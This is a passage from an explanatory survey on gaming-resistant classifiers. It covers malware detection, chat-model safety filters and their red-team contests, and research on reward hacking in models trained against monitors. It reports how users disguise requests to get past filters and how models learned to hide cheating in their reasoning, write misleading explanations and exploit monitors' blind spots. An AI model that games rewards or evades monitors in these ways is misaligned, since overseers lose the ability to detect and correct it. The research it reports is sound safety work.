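The stakes in Kenya were small, with an average payment of $3 to $4 in the challenges with disclosed rules. That was about the size of a typical digital loan there at the time, but far less than people can gain from a mortgage or a successful malware campaign. Each challenge also lasted less than a week, which gave participants little time to get better at faking.

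The participants also had little reason to organise, because the app gave different people different rules and a trick that worked for one person might be useless to another. A public rule that applies to everyone would reward people who share or sell tricks. One online worker in the survey pointed out that two friends could leave a call open all day.

Tools like this would change the costs that the robust rule depends on. Suppose an app that places calls automatically cut their cost to a tenth of the estimate. The robust income rule would then lead a typical participant with the app to make about 11 extra calls a week instead of one. People without the app would behave as before, so the number of calls would be a better indicator of who had the app than of who had a high income.

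The rules were also linear, with at most three behaviours each. Measuring costs for about 60 behaviours took 19 weeks of payments, and a neural network that reads whole messages has no comparable list of features whose costs could be measured. Even for a simple rule, an operator would have to keep the costs up to date. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that market prices could sometimes help, since a fall in the price of a phone call would indicate that calls had become easier to fake.

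## Which features stay informative after people adapt?

Most designers can't run an experiment like the one in Kenya to measure how hard each feature is to fake, so they have to judge in advance which features will stay informative. A feature might do so because it causes the outcome, so that people who change it really do improve. It might be harder to fake for the people the classifier is meant to catch than for everyone else. Evaders might need it to get what they want. Or the designer might define the category by an effect, so that a disguised case still belongs to it.

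### Causes of the outcome

If practice makes people better programmers, an employer can openly reward practice, and practice will still be a sign of skill however many applicants respond by practicing more. But it is often hard to know what causes what. Children with books at home tend to do well at school, but perhaps only because educated parents both provide books and help with homework. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) includes such hidden common causes among three causal structures that can separate a measure from the real goal.

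Miller and colleagues prove that rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose the data show that skill goes together with open-source contributions, but not which causes which. Suppose also that a program can always find a classifier that makes people improve, or report that none exists. An employer specifies that applicants can change only their contributions and that the aim is to raise their skill. The program will find a classifier if contributions cause skill, and report that none exists if they don't. Repeating this for every pair of related features would reveal the direction of each cause, which past data alone generally can't do. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect. An experiment can supply the missing causal knowledge.

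Knowing the causes isn't enough either, because people choose the response that takes the least effort. Suppose an employer looks only at a coding test, and each extra hour of daily practice adds one unit of skill. In a numerical version of Miller and colleagues' example, raising the test score by 1 through test tricks alone takes 0.625 units of effort. With the same test and the same causes of skill, practice could either make the tricks easier to learn or take time away from them. If it makes them easier to learn, raising the score by 1 while practising half an hour more takes only 0.5 units of effort, so applicants do that and their skill rises by 0.5. If it takes time away from them, the easiest way to gain the same point is to practise half an hour less, and skill falls by 0.5.

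*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows how a designer can weight features so that people gain more from real effort than from cheating. For example, suppose a teacher grades a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 marks to each, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating is the quickest way to raise either mark. But if the two count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 to the final grade and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5, so students do best by studying. Here, studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

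No weighting of the marks can make studying worthwhile if students can raise every mark more by spending the same time cheating. For example, if an hour of studying added only 1.4 marks to each piece of work, students would do better to split the hour evenly between the two kinds of cheating, which would add 1.5 to each. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such substitution is the only obstacle. If any rule that rewards higher marks can get students to study, a simple weighted sum can too, and an efficient algorithm can find the weights. A review site could similarly combine restaurants' ratings with their visitor numbers, because better food improves both, even though owners can fake either.

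The teacher must know what each hour achieves, and Miller and colleagues point out that this is causal knowledge too. Suitable rules are harder to find when features also affect one another, according to *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), and people may not know the rule or its causal background. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) explains that the classifier also has to allow for changes in people's features and the resulting changes in their true labels.

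A feature that people can easily fake may discourage them from improving while it is still informative. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that hires using one causal feature, such as education that makes people more productive, and one that is only correlated with talent. While the firm's rule is secret, talented applicants can rely on the second feature and invest less in the first. If the firm publishes its rule, everyone copies the second feature, and talented applicants have to invest in the first to stand out. The firm can then get better predictions or more productive staff. But applicants bear the burden of the extra effort, and in most cases where the firm gains from publishing, they would prefer secrecy.

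### Features that cost the right people less

A feature can be useful without causing anything. The economist Michael Spence showed this with education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers produce 2 and others 1, and employers can't tell them apart before hiring. Education adds nothing to what anyone produces, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2.

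Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units would cost the less productive workers 1.5, which is more than the extra 1 they would earn, so they don't get it. The more productive workers do, because it costs them only 0.75. Employers then find that the more educated workers are more productive, as they believed. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 has the same result. Spence concludes that a feature people can change will stay informative only if changing it costs less for those with more of the quality the employer wants.

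Manipulation can therefore make a classifier more accurate. Suppose 50 qualified and 50 unqualified people apply for a job, and the employer accepts anyone with a certain certificate, which doesn't affect job performance. At first, 30 of the qualified applicants and 20 of the unqualified ones have the certificate. Each applicant values being accepted at 1, and those without the certificate can get it at the costs shown.

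| Cost for the qualified | Cost for the unqualified | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can get one | Nobody can get one | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 30% |

In the second row, 20 qualified people get a certificate just to pass, and each certificate corrects the mistake of rejecting a qualified person. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* points out that a firm benefits in the same way when it raises its threshold to allow for manipulation.

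The benefit depends on the value of being accepted as well as the costs. If being accepted became worth 2, unqualified applicants would also pay 1.5 for a certificate, and accuracy would fall to 50%. The benefit also depends on costs varying with applicants' quality rather than with something else, such as how much money they have. If half of the qualified applicants had to pay 1.5, ten of them would go without a certificate and accuracy would be 70%. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) studies groups whose costs differ in this way.

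Even a signal that works can leave people worse off. If Spence's two groups are the same size and employers ignore education, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With the cut-off at 1.5 units of education, the less productive workers earn 1 and the others keep 1.25 after paying for it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the effort that qualified people make to pass the "cost of strategy".

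A feature can stop being informative when it becomes easy for everyone to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where most bids were between $30 and $250. Before language models, an application that was one standard deviation more closely tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who put in the effort to do it were more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models came into wide use, employers paid much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

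To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any tailoring. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation and other visible characteristics couldn't make up for the lost signal, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The simulation removes the signal completely and holds everything else fixed, so it doesn't measure the total effect of language models on the site. But the loss of the signal itself appears in the real data, and it happened because a new tool made writing easy for everyone, without anyone having to learn how to evade a particular employer's rule.

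### Features the evader needs

Some features are hard to change because changing them would defeat the evader's purpose. A coded message has to make sense to its intended readers, which limits how many words people can replace. Malware has to do something harmful on the victim's computer.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues looked for features of malicious PDF files that stay informative after attackers adapt. They call a feature *conserved* if changing it alone would stop the malware from working. One well-known detector used 6,087 features, each recording whether a file contained a particular structure, and only 8 of them were conserved. A standard statistical method for choosing the 8 most useful features picked only 3 of the conserved ones. Many of the best predictors, such as whether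 the file names an author, reflected what Tong and colleagues call attackers' "laziness", and attackers can easily change them.

They then tested several versions of the detector against a program that automatically alters malicious files and checks that they still work.

| Detector | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|
| Original | 16% |
| Retrained on simulated evasion that can change any feature | 62% |
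| Retrained on simulated evasion that can't change the 8 conserved features | 87% |
| Using only the 8 conserved features | 100% |

The last version isn't practical, even though it looks best. When Tong and colleagues set it to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware, and other evasion methods could defeat it. The conserved features were more useful as a limit on the simulated evasion. With that limit, the detector can still use its other features, but it trains on changes that a real attacker could make instead of on many imaginary files that could never do any harm.

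### A test of behaviour under drift

*Trident*, a malware detector for Windows, relies partly on what programs do when they run. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) collected reports on the behaviour of 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless programs in sealed test environments. They built the detector using programs from September 2019 and tested it on programs from the next 12 months.

Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, read the reports on 4,307 malicious programs and wrote 13,998 rules describing suspicious behaviour. Saul and colleagues discarded rules that didn't work properly or that matched any of 7,006 harmless programs from the same month. That left 8,648, which they grouped by similarity. The rules classify a program as harmless if it matches none of them and as malware if it matches more than six groups. Trident takes a majority vote of these rules, the language model's own reading of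 the report, and a conventional classifier that examines the file without running it.

| Detector | Malware missed | Harmless programs flagged | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | 6.4% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Conventional classifier, retrained monthly | 4.2% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Behavioural rules, with the language model deciding unclear cases | 6.4% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Neurlux, an earlier neural network trained on behaviour | 7.5% | 0.97% | 0.957 |
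| Trident | 3.6% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

For the first eight months, the conventional classifier had a slightly higher F1 score than Trident's behavioural rules. By the end of the year, its score had dropped from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's was still 0.975. In the last month, the conventional classifier missed 15% of malware from families it had trained on, while the behavioural rules missed 3%. The rules also missed less malware from new families in 11 of the 12 months, although the difference was under 5 percentage points in six of those 11. Trident used no new labels, whereas monthly retraining used expert labels for 1% of the previous month's programs.

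Behavioural features alone don't explain this result, because Neurlux and two simpler classifiers also used behaviour reports, and their accuracy declined in the second half of the year. Saul and colleagues suggest that the language model did better because it can use general knowledge about what a behaviour means. In an earlier dataset, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware reports, so an ordinary learning algorithm would have treated it as evidence of malware. A language model can use the fact that Spotify is a music service. Even with general knowledge, Gemini flagged 8.8% of harmless programs when it judged a sample of reports without any rules.

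Gemini's training data could have included information about malware from 2019 and 2020. To check whether this explained the results, Saul and colleagues collected 4,896 malicious programs from 2026, after the model's training data ended. They wrote rules from most of these programs and tested the rules on the other 589. The rules detected 93.9% of them, close to the 94.2% detected in the older data, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The check wasn't a second test of drift, because the programs used to write and test the rules came from the same year. It also included no new harmless programs, so it can't show how many false alarms the rules would raise in 2026.

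Malware has to act on a victim's computer, but not in a test environment. Most of the malware that the rules missed had left very short reports, either because it crashed or because it recognised the environment and stayed inactive. The conventional classifier could still examine these files, which is why combining it with the rules worked well. The malware in the test also wasn't written in response to Trident. If behavioural rules like these became common, malware authors would have more reason to find new ways of doing the same damage. Saul and colleagues argue that this is harder than altering a file's appearance, which is plausible, but their data can't show how much harder.

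### Categories defined by effect

A designer can also define the target by its effect rather than its form. A marketplace that bans elephant ivory, for instance, doesn't have to change its definition when sellers stop using the word "ivory". A platform could define harassment by a message's effect on its recipient, so that a sex educator could use words that an abuser also uses.

This keeps the labels stable, but the classifier still has to predict them from features, and a feature may resemble the effect without being the effect. Gemini classified one harmless program as malware partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When Saul and colleagues turned this reason into a rule, it matched 158 of the 7,006 harmless programs. Malware changes these settings, but some harmless programs have a legitimate reason to change them too.

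### Can designers sort features into stable and gameable?

One could use these four reasons to sort features into two lists. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) does something similar for university admissions. It treats an applicant's age and school as fixed, and language test scores as open to change. This makes it much easier to learn how applicants respond, because the model has to track changes in only a few features.

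The main objection is that such a list treats the cost of changing a feature as either infinite or zero. People can change most features at some cost, and some families move house to get their children into a particular school. In Kenya, the measured cost of increasing the number of people who text you was about 170 times that of sending more texts, with making calls in between, so the line between "stable" and "gameable" features could be drawn almost anywhere in that range.

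A ranking by cost avoids this problem. In the lender's example, manipulating a feature adds β²/c to the score, where β is the feature's weight and c is the cost of changing it. A feature that is 100 times as costly to change can therefore have 10 times the weight and cause the same distortion. So Chen and colleagues' two lists are a reasonable shortcut when the costs are far apart and the stakes are well below the higher cost. But the designer should say what the stakes are, because the lists may fail when people have more to gain.

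The objection also matters less for some features than for others. If changing a feature is a real improvement, it helps when the feature is easy to change. A signal like the certificate has to be easy enough to get that some people will make the effort, and the employer made more mistakes when nobody could get one. When evaders need a feature to do harm, changing it means giving up some of that harm. If malware can avoid detection only by doing less damage, the detector reduces the damage even when it misses the file.

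### What if the lasting features predict poorly?

Causes can be weaker predictors than symptoms. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites work by Hardt and Kim showing that classifiers restricted to causal features are less accurate. Its own method favours causal features but lost little accuracy. The loss was also small for a model in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), which explained 74.5% of the variation in patients' length of hospital stay using 21 features chosen by a causal method, compared with 76.1% using every feature.

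These comparisons use data in which nobody had responded to the model, so they favour the symptoms. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which researchers train models of lung cancer risk on one kind of study and apply them to another. The model without causal constraints has lower error on familiar data but higher error when the relations among the features change. The change isn't caused by gaming, so the example supports the general idea but doesn't show how large the causally constrained model's advantage would be when people adapt.

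A designer can use more than one kind of feature. Trident's conventional classifier caught malware that left no useful behaviour report, and its behavioural rules caught malware that no longer resembled known malware. Features that are easy to fake can stay in use as long as the decision doesn't depend on them alone.

### What if the effect comes too late?

The most informative events often happen after the decision. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* reports that, in a second hospital dataset, features known at admission or before surgery explained 31 to 34% of the variation in length of stay. Adding events during the stay, such as complications and time in intensive care, raised this to 71%, but those events happen too late to help plan the admission. Employers in Spence's signaling model similarly learn how productive someone is only after hiring them. A platform that blocks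 a message never finds out what effect the message would have had.

Sometimes a designer can observe the effect early. Running a program in a test environment shows what it does before it reaches a victim, but this can take five minutes or more. Saul and colleagues therefore suggest handling the easy cases by other means first. Where the effect can't be observed early, the operator can classify using the features available at the time and use the later outcomes as labels for retraining.

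If operators can't wait for outcomes and retrain a classifier on its own decisions, it can become too lenient. Xie and Zhang show that this can happen even when every change people make is a real improvement. Each round of applicants has better features than the last training set, so the classifier labels many of them as qualified, and the next classifier, trained on those labels, is more lenient. When humans labelled only one case for every 20 that the classifier labelled, the acceptance rate approached 100% on several datasets. Under some conditions, the share of applicants who were really qualified fell at the same time, because a more lenient classifier gave them less reason to improve.

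## How are the safety filters on chat models kept up to date?

A company that runs a chat model has to decide which answers to block before it finds out whether someone will build a weapon with the model's help. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate classifiers, usually called safety filters, in case a model answers anyway. These filters have to recognise harmful requests that nobody has made yet, and users can change the wording at will.

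### Input and output filters

An *input filter* checks a request before the model answers it, so it has to predict what the answer would contain. An *output filter* checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Because users see the words as they appear, the output filter has to classify the answer before it is complete.

Input and output filters work better together. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the filters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They sampled requests from people who had been trying to get past the company's filters. With only its own safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 14% of these requests. An input filter lowered this to 2%, and adding an output filter lowered it to 0.5%.

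People change how they word their requests once they know about a filter, because they can see within seconds from a refusal that their wording failed. Someone who wants help with a weapon can rephrase the request and try again, and so can a nurse if the filter mistakenly blocks a question about a fatal dose. People sometimes get past these filters, much as they use coded wording to get past moderation on social media.

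Disguising a request to get past a filter also makes it harder for the chat model to understand the request and answer it well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in plain form and in two disguised forms. It answered 74% of the plain questions correctly, but only 49% and 32% of the disguised ones. Someone who gets past a filter this way may therefore get a much worse answer. But one disguise lowered accuracy much less than the other, which suggests that people could find others that lower it even less.

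### Training data from written rules

Developers of conventional filters collect thousands of real examples and label them by hand. Sharma and colleagues instead start from a list of written rules, which they call a constitution, and use language models to write the examples. In the rules on chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The process has four steps:

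1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates, rephrases and otherwise varies these examples, so that the filters don't come to depend on particular wording.
3. A language model writes further examples that imitate known attempts to get past filters.
4. Developers train both filters on all of this, together with a large collection of ordinary harmless requests.

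When developers decide that the filters should treat a topic differently, they edit the rules and generate new training data. They don't have to relabel old examples by hand, but they still have to retrain and test the filters. Sharma and colleagues don't report how long this takes.

In a contest with prizes of up to $15,000, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get a prototype with safety filters to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants could adapt because they knew how the system was built and, for most of the contest, could submit a second attempt after learning which answers had counted. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

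A later version, for chemical weapons only, was practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It blocked 95% of attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, those attempts came from a fixed collection, so nobody had the chance to adapt to the new filters. As of early 2025, only the earlier, unusable version had withstood people determined to get past it.

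### Cheaper filters in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues changed the design in three ways. They replaced the separate filters with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and the answer together, because a sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. They also had a lightweight filter check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better filter. Finally, for the lightweight filter they used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the chat model's internal activity.

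A probe needs almost no extra computation because it reads the internal activity that the chat model has already produced while writing its answer. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is harder. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two conversations can begin identically and only one of them become harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to treat their shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, and then weight each position t by its averaged score z:

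weight at t = exp(z at t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions.

If the opening scores −3 and a later harmful passage scores +3, the passage counts about 400 times as much as the opening, so the probe isn't penalised for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm, which makes sense because a single alarm cuts off the answer.

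The final system passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second filter and combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the second filter 0.45. The table compares it with earlier versions. A serious failure is a strategy that got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
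|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the rebuilt 2025 design cost about as much as the original, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

The improvement in protection is less certain. Participants could adapt and spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, but at the rebuilt design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only about 3.7 serious failures, with a 12% chance of one or none. The combined results for the three newer systems are stronger evidence, with 8 failures where the old rate predicts about 19. This comparison is still rough, because the protected models differed and some questions and rewards changed. Experts outside the contest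 also found strategies that worked across most questions against the two-stage system without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 system. But their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement can't come from the new design. Some of the refusals may have been correct, so the final system would wrongly refuse at most 500 requests in a million.

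An average like this doesn't show who gets refused. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary ones, and biologists have had similar trouble. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed its filters in August to block about 85% fewer biology requests, in order to reduce false positives. It still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The figure suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the looser filters miss more misuse.

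### Updating from a handful of cases

Written rules describe harmful topics, but they can't list every form a request might take. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes accepting that some new strategies for evading the filter will work at first, and blocking each one soon after it appears. The paper assumes that a slower check, such as human review, can identify harmful answers after the model has given them.

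Once the operator finds a successful request, a language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes similar requests about other harmful subjects. The operator retrains the input filter on up to 1,000 of these for each strategy, mixed with ordinary requests, and adjusts its threshold to keep refusals close to their earlier level.

Peng and colleagues tested this on three chat models and six known strategies for evading the filter. After the filter had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of new requests using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the strategies, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Across both kinds of request, retraining on the observed cases alone left an average success rate of 12%, and adding the generated ones reduced it to about 1.3%.

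Researchers also tried having a language model write text patterns for the software to block. These patterns worked well against the original strategies but much less well against altered versions, as one would expect after hundreds of variants replaced Instagram's banned tags.

Retraining increased refusals of ordinary requests only slightly, perhaps partly because the ordinary requests used for training and testing came from the same collection. The filter takes no more computation to run after an update, but each update requires generating examples and retraining. "Rapid" refers mainly to how few cases the method needs, since Peng and colleagues don't report how long an update would take in practice.

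The altered strategies were also fixed in advance, so nobody adapted them to the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew about the method might design strategies around it. Participants in Anthropic's contests could adapt, but each contest tested a particular version of the filters, whereas on a real service the attacks and the filters both keep changing.

Even a perfect update can't block misuse that happened before it. Suppose 20 people a day use a new strategy, and the operator takes three days to find it and update the filter. People will have used it 60 times by then. This may be acceptable if misuse requires weeks of conversation or each answer does little harm, but not if a single answer could enable a catastrophe. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on rapid response alone when one answer could do substantial harm.

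Anthropic made a targeted update of this kind in 2026, after one strategy for getting past its safeguards had led to US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the strategy in over 99% of cases. Peng and colleagues found a similar rate for strategies their filter had already seen, but their results were considerably worse for altered versions. The 99% figure gives little indication of how well Anthropic's classifier would block altered versions of the strategy.

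### Filters that read the policy

A conventional filter infers its rules from labelled examples, so changing the rules means retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the filter is a language model that receives a written policy along with each item. The model reasons about how the policy applies before classifying the item.

A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, for example. If the forum later decided to allow posts that only complain about cheaters, it would change a sentence in the policy, and the filter would apply the new wording to the next post. The forum should still test the new wording before using it. OpenAI reports that it can update policies in its internal version, Safety Reasoner, faster than it can retrain a classifier, but doesn't give a figure. OpenAI often starts with stricter policies when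 it launches a new model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test of whether these filters judge each item correctly under several policies at once. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3% of items and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model. Even an accurate filter can score low on this test. One that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

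On two public moderation tests, the larger version had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.79. *PAM* (2025), which compares filters that enforce written policies, gives the smaller version an average score of 0.81 across seven tests, ranging from 0.69 to 0.93. None of these figures measures how often the filter would wrongly refuse a request on a real service.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a reasoning model. Reasoning about every item is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small filters to pick out content on sensitive subjects, such as biology, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. Sometimes the check runs in the background so users don't have to wait for it.

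OpenAI's results don't show how well the filter would work against people who adapt to it. The *Technical Report* includes tests with hostile requests, but these use gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against. Anyone can download and study the model, so the usual assumption in strategic classification that people know the rule is fairly realistic here, at least when the policy is also public. The model's written reasoning isn't a dependable safeguard, because it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

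This design is best suited to a category whose definition changes, because a platform that bans a new subject can add it to the written policy. When people start asking about an already banned subject in a new way, a clearer policy helps only if the filter also recognises the request.

Other work on filters that reason mostly tries to make them more efficient or to make policies easier to write. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, finds that filters trained to reason need far fewer training examples, and tests limits on how long they reason. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes YuFeng-XGuard, a filter from Alibaba that gives a verdict with its first token and explains it only on request. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard.

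### Are the filters good enough in late 2026?

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause is one of the steps the essay says the company has taken to slow down for safety, and Johnson (2026) quotes that step in full in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

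The pause is separate from the delay in Johnson's headline. According to Lotz (2026), that delay is at least six weeks and applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model that doesn't exist yet (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei's statement is compatible with the good results that Cunningham and colleagues published in January. Their tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the essay also covers cyberattacks. The required standard also rises with a model's abilities. If a new model makes each missed request twice as likely to lead to serious harm, the filter has to miss half as many to keep the risk the same. Anthropic could achieve some of this by lowering the threshold for blocking, but the filter would then refuse more legitimate requests. The passage on the pause gives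 no acceptable level of misses or wrongful refusals, so outsiders can't tell how far the filters are from the standard.

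## What happens when a model is trained against its own monitor?

When developers use a classifier to decide what a model learns, training can change the model itself, whereas people trying to get past a chat model's filters can change only what they type. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, such as by tampering with the tests that check a piece of code. Developers can try to prevent this by running a monitor during training and lowering the score of every answer it flags. The monitor can be a *judge*, a second language model that rates how suspicious an answer looks, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. With either monitor, training may reward evading detection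 as well as honest work.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the first clear evidence of this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. Some of the cheating continued, but the reasoning no longer made it obvious. The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) relays Josh Levy's objection that the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could avoid the penalty just by leaving its plan out of the reasoning. Baker and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect on the reasoning. A monitor that also saw the code might have made honest work easier than cheating.

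### Three tasks with loopholes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks to study how the choice of monitor affects the result.

| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Passing every test | Replacing the tests |
| Medical questions | Agreeing with a doctor's answer, or half as much for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess | Agreeing with the patient |
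| Short biographies | Accuracy, quality and the number of facts, which counts double | Inventing facts |

Each setting was run ten times with different random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems. The model answered without writing out any reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers or its internal activity.

Most of the experiments used the coding task, where every unmonitored run ended in hacking. The judge, a much larger Qwen model, classified 86% of sample answers correctly before training. The probe, trained on examples of deception and flattery from other datasets, classified 76% correctly. When Wong and colleagues penalised the answers that either monitor flagged, most runs still ended in hacking. The resulting models also solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

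The two monitors failed in different ways. Under the judge, 29% of the hacks came with explanations that made the code look legitimate, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. These explanations were only weakly linked to the judge's mistakes, so they account for only part of its failure. With the probe, the model first settled on hacks that the probe already missed. The model's internal activity then changed, so the same text received a lower probe score than it would have at the start. Wong and colleagues call this change *representation drift*.

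### Random errors and patterned errors

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy by taking the correct labels for which answers were hacks and flipping a random 10% or 30% of them. Both reduced hacking and improved performance at least as much as the real monitors did, even though the 70% monitor was less accurate than either real monitor had been before training.

The expected rewards help to explain this. Correct code earns 3 points, code that runs earns another 0.5, and a flag costs 3. A successful hack collects the full 3.5 points, but the 90% monitor flags nine hacks in ten:

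3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

By the time hacking usually took off, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. The monitor wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, so trying is worth

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Trying therefore pays better than hacking. Changing the style of the hack doesn't help, because the monitor flags every style equally often.

A real monitor misses some kinds of hack far more often than others, and training can lead the model to the ones it often misses. If the model finds a kind that the monitor flags only a quarter of the time, hacking that way is worth 2.75, however accurate the monitor is on average. In the terms of strategic classification, that hack is the model's best response, which it finds through training.

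The 70% monitor shouldn't be expected to prevent hacking, even though its errors are random, because by the same arithmetic it makes hacking worth 1.4 and trying worth only 0.65. It compares well with the real monitors, probably because their accuracy fell so much during training.

Lie detectors show a similar pattern. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up training so that a lie was worth 2 if the detector missed it and −1 if the detector caught it, while the truth was worth 1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average lie is worth

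2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p,

which is less than 1 once p is above one third. A detector with random errors that caught 40% of lies would therefore make honesty the better choice. In the experiments, models that learned by trying out answers lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The gap between one third and 70% gives a rough idea of how much a model can gain by learning which lies the detector misses. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers, and so couldn't experiment, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

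A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, two judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, started with almost the same accuracy (86% and 85%). Models trained against the Qwen judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, and those trained against GLM solved 19.4%. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

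### A probe trained on the model's own hacks

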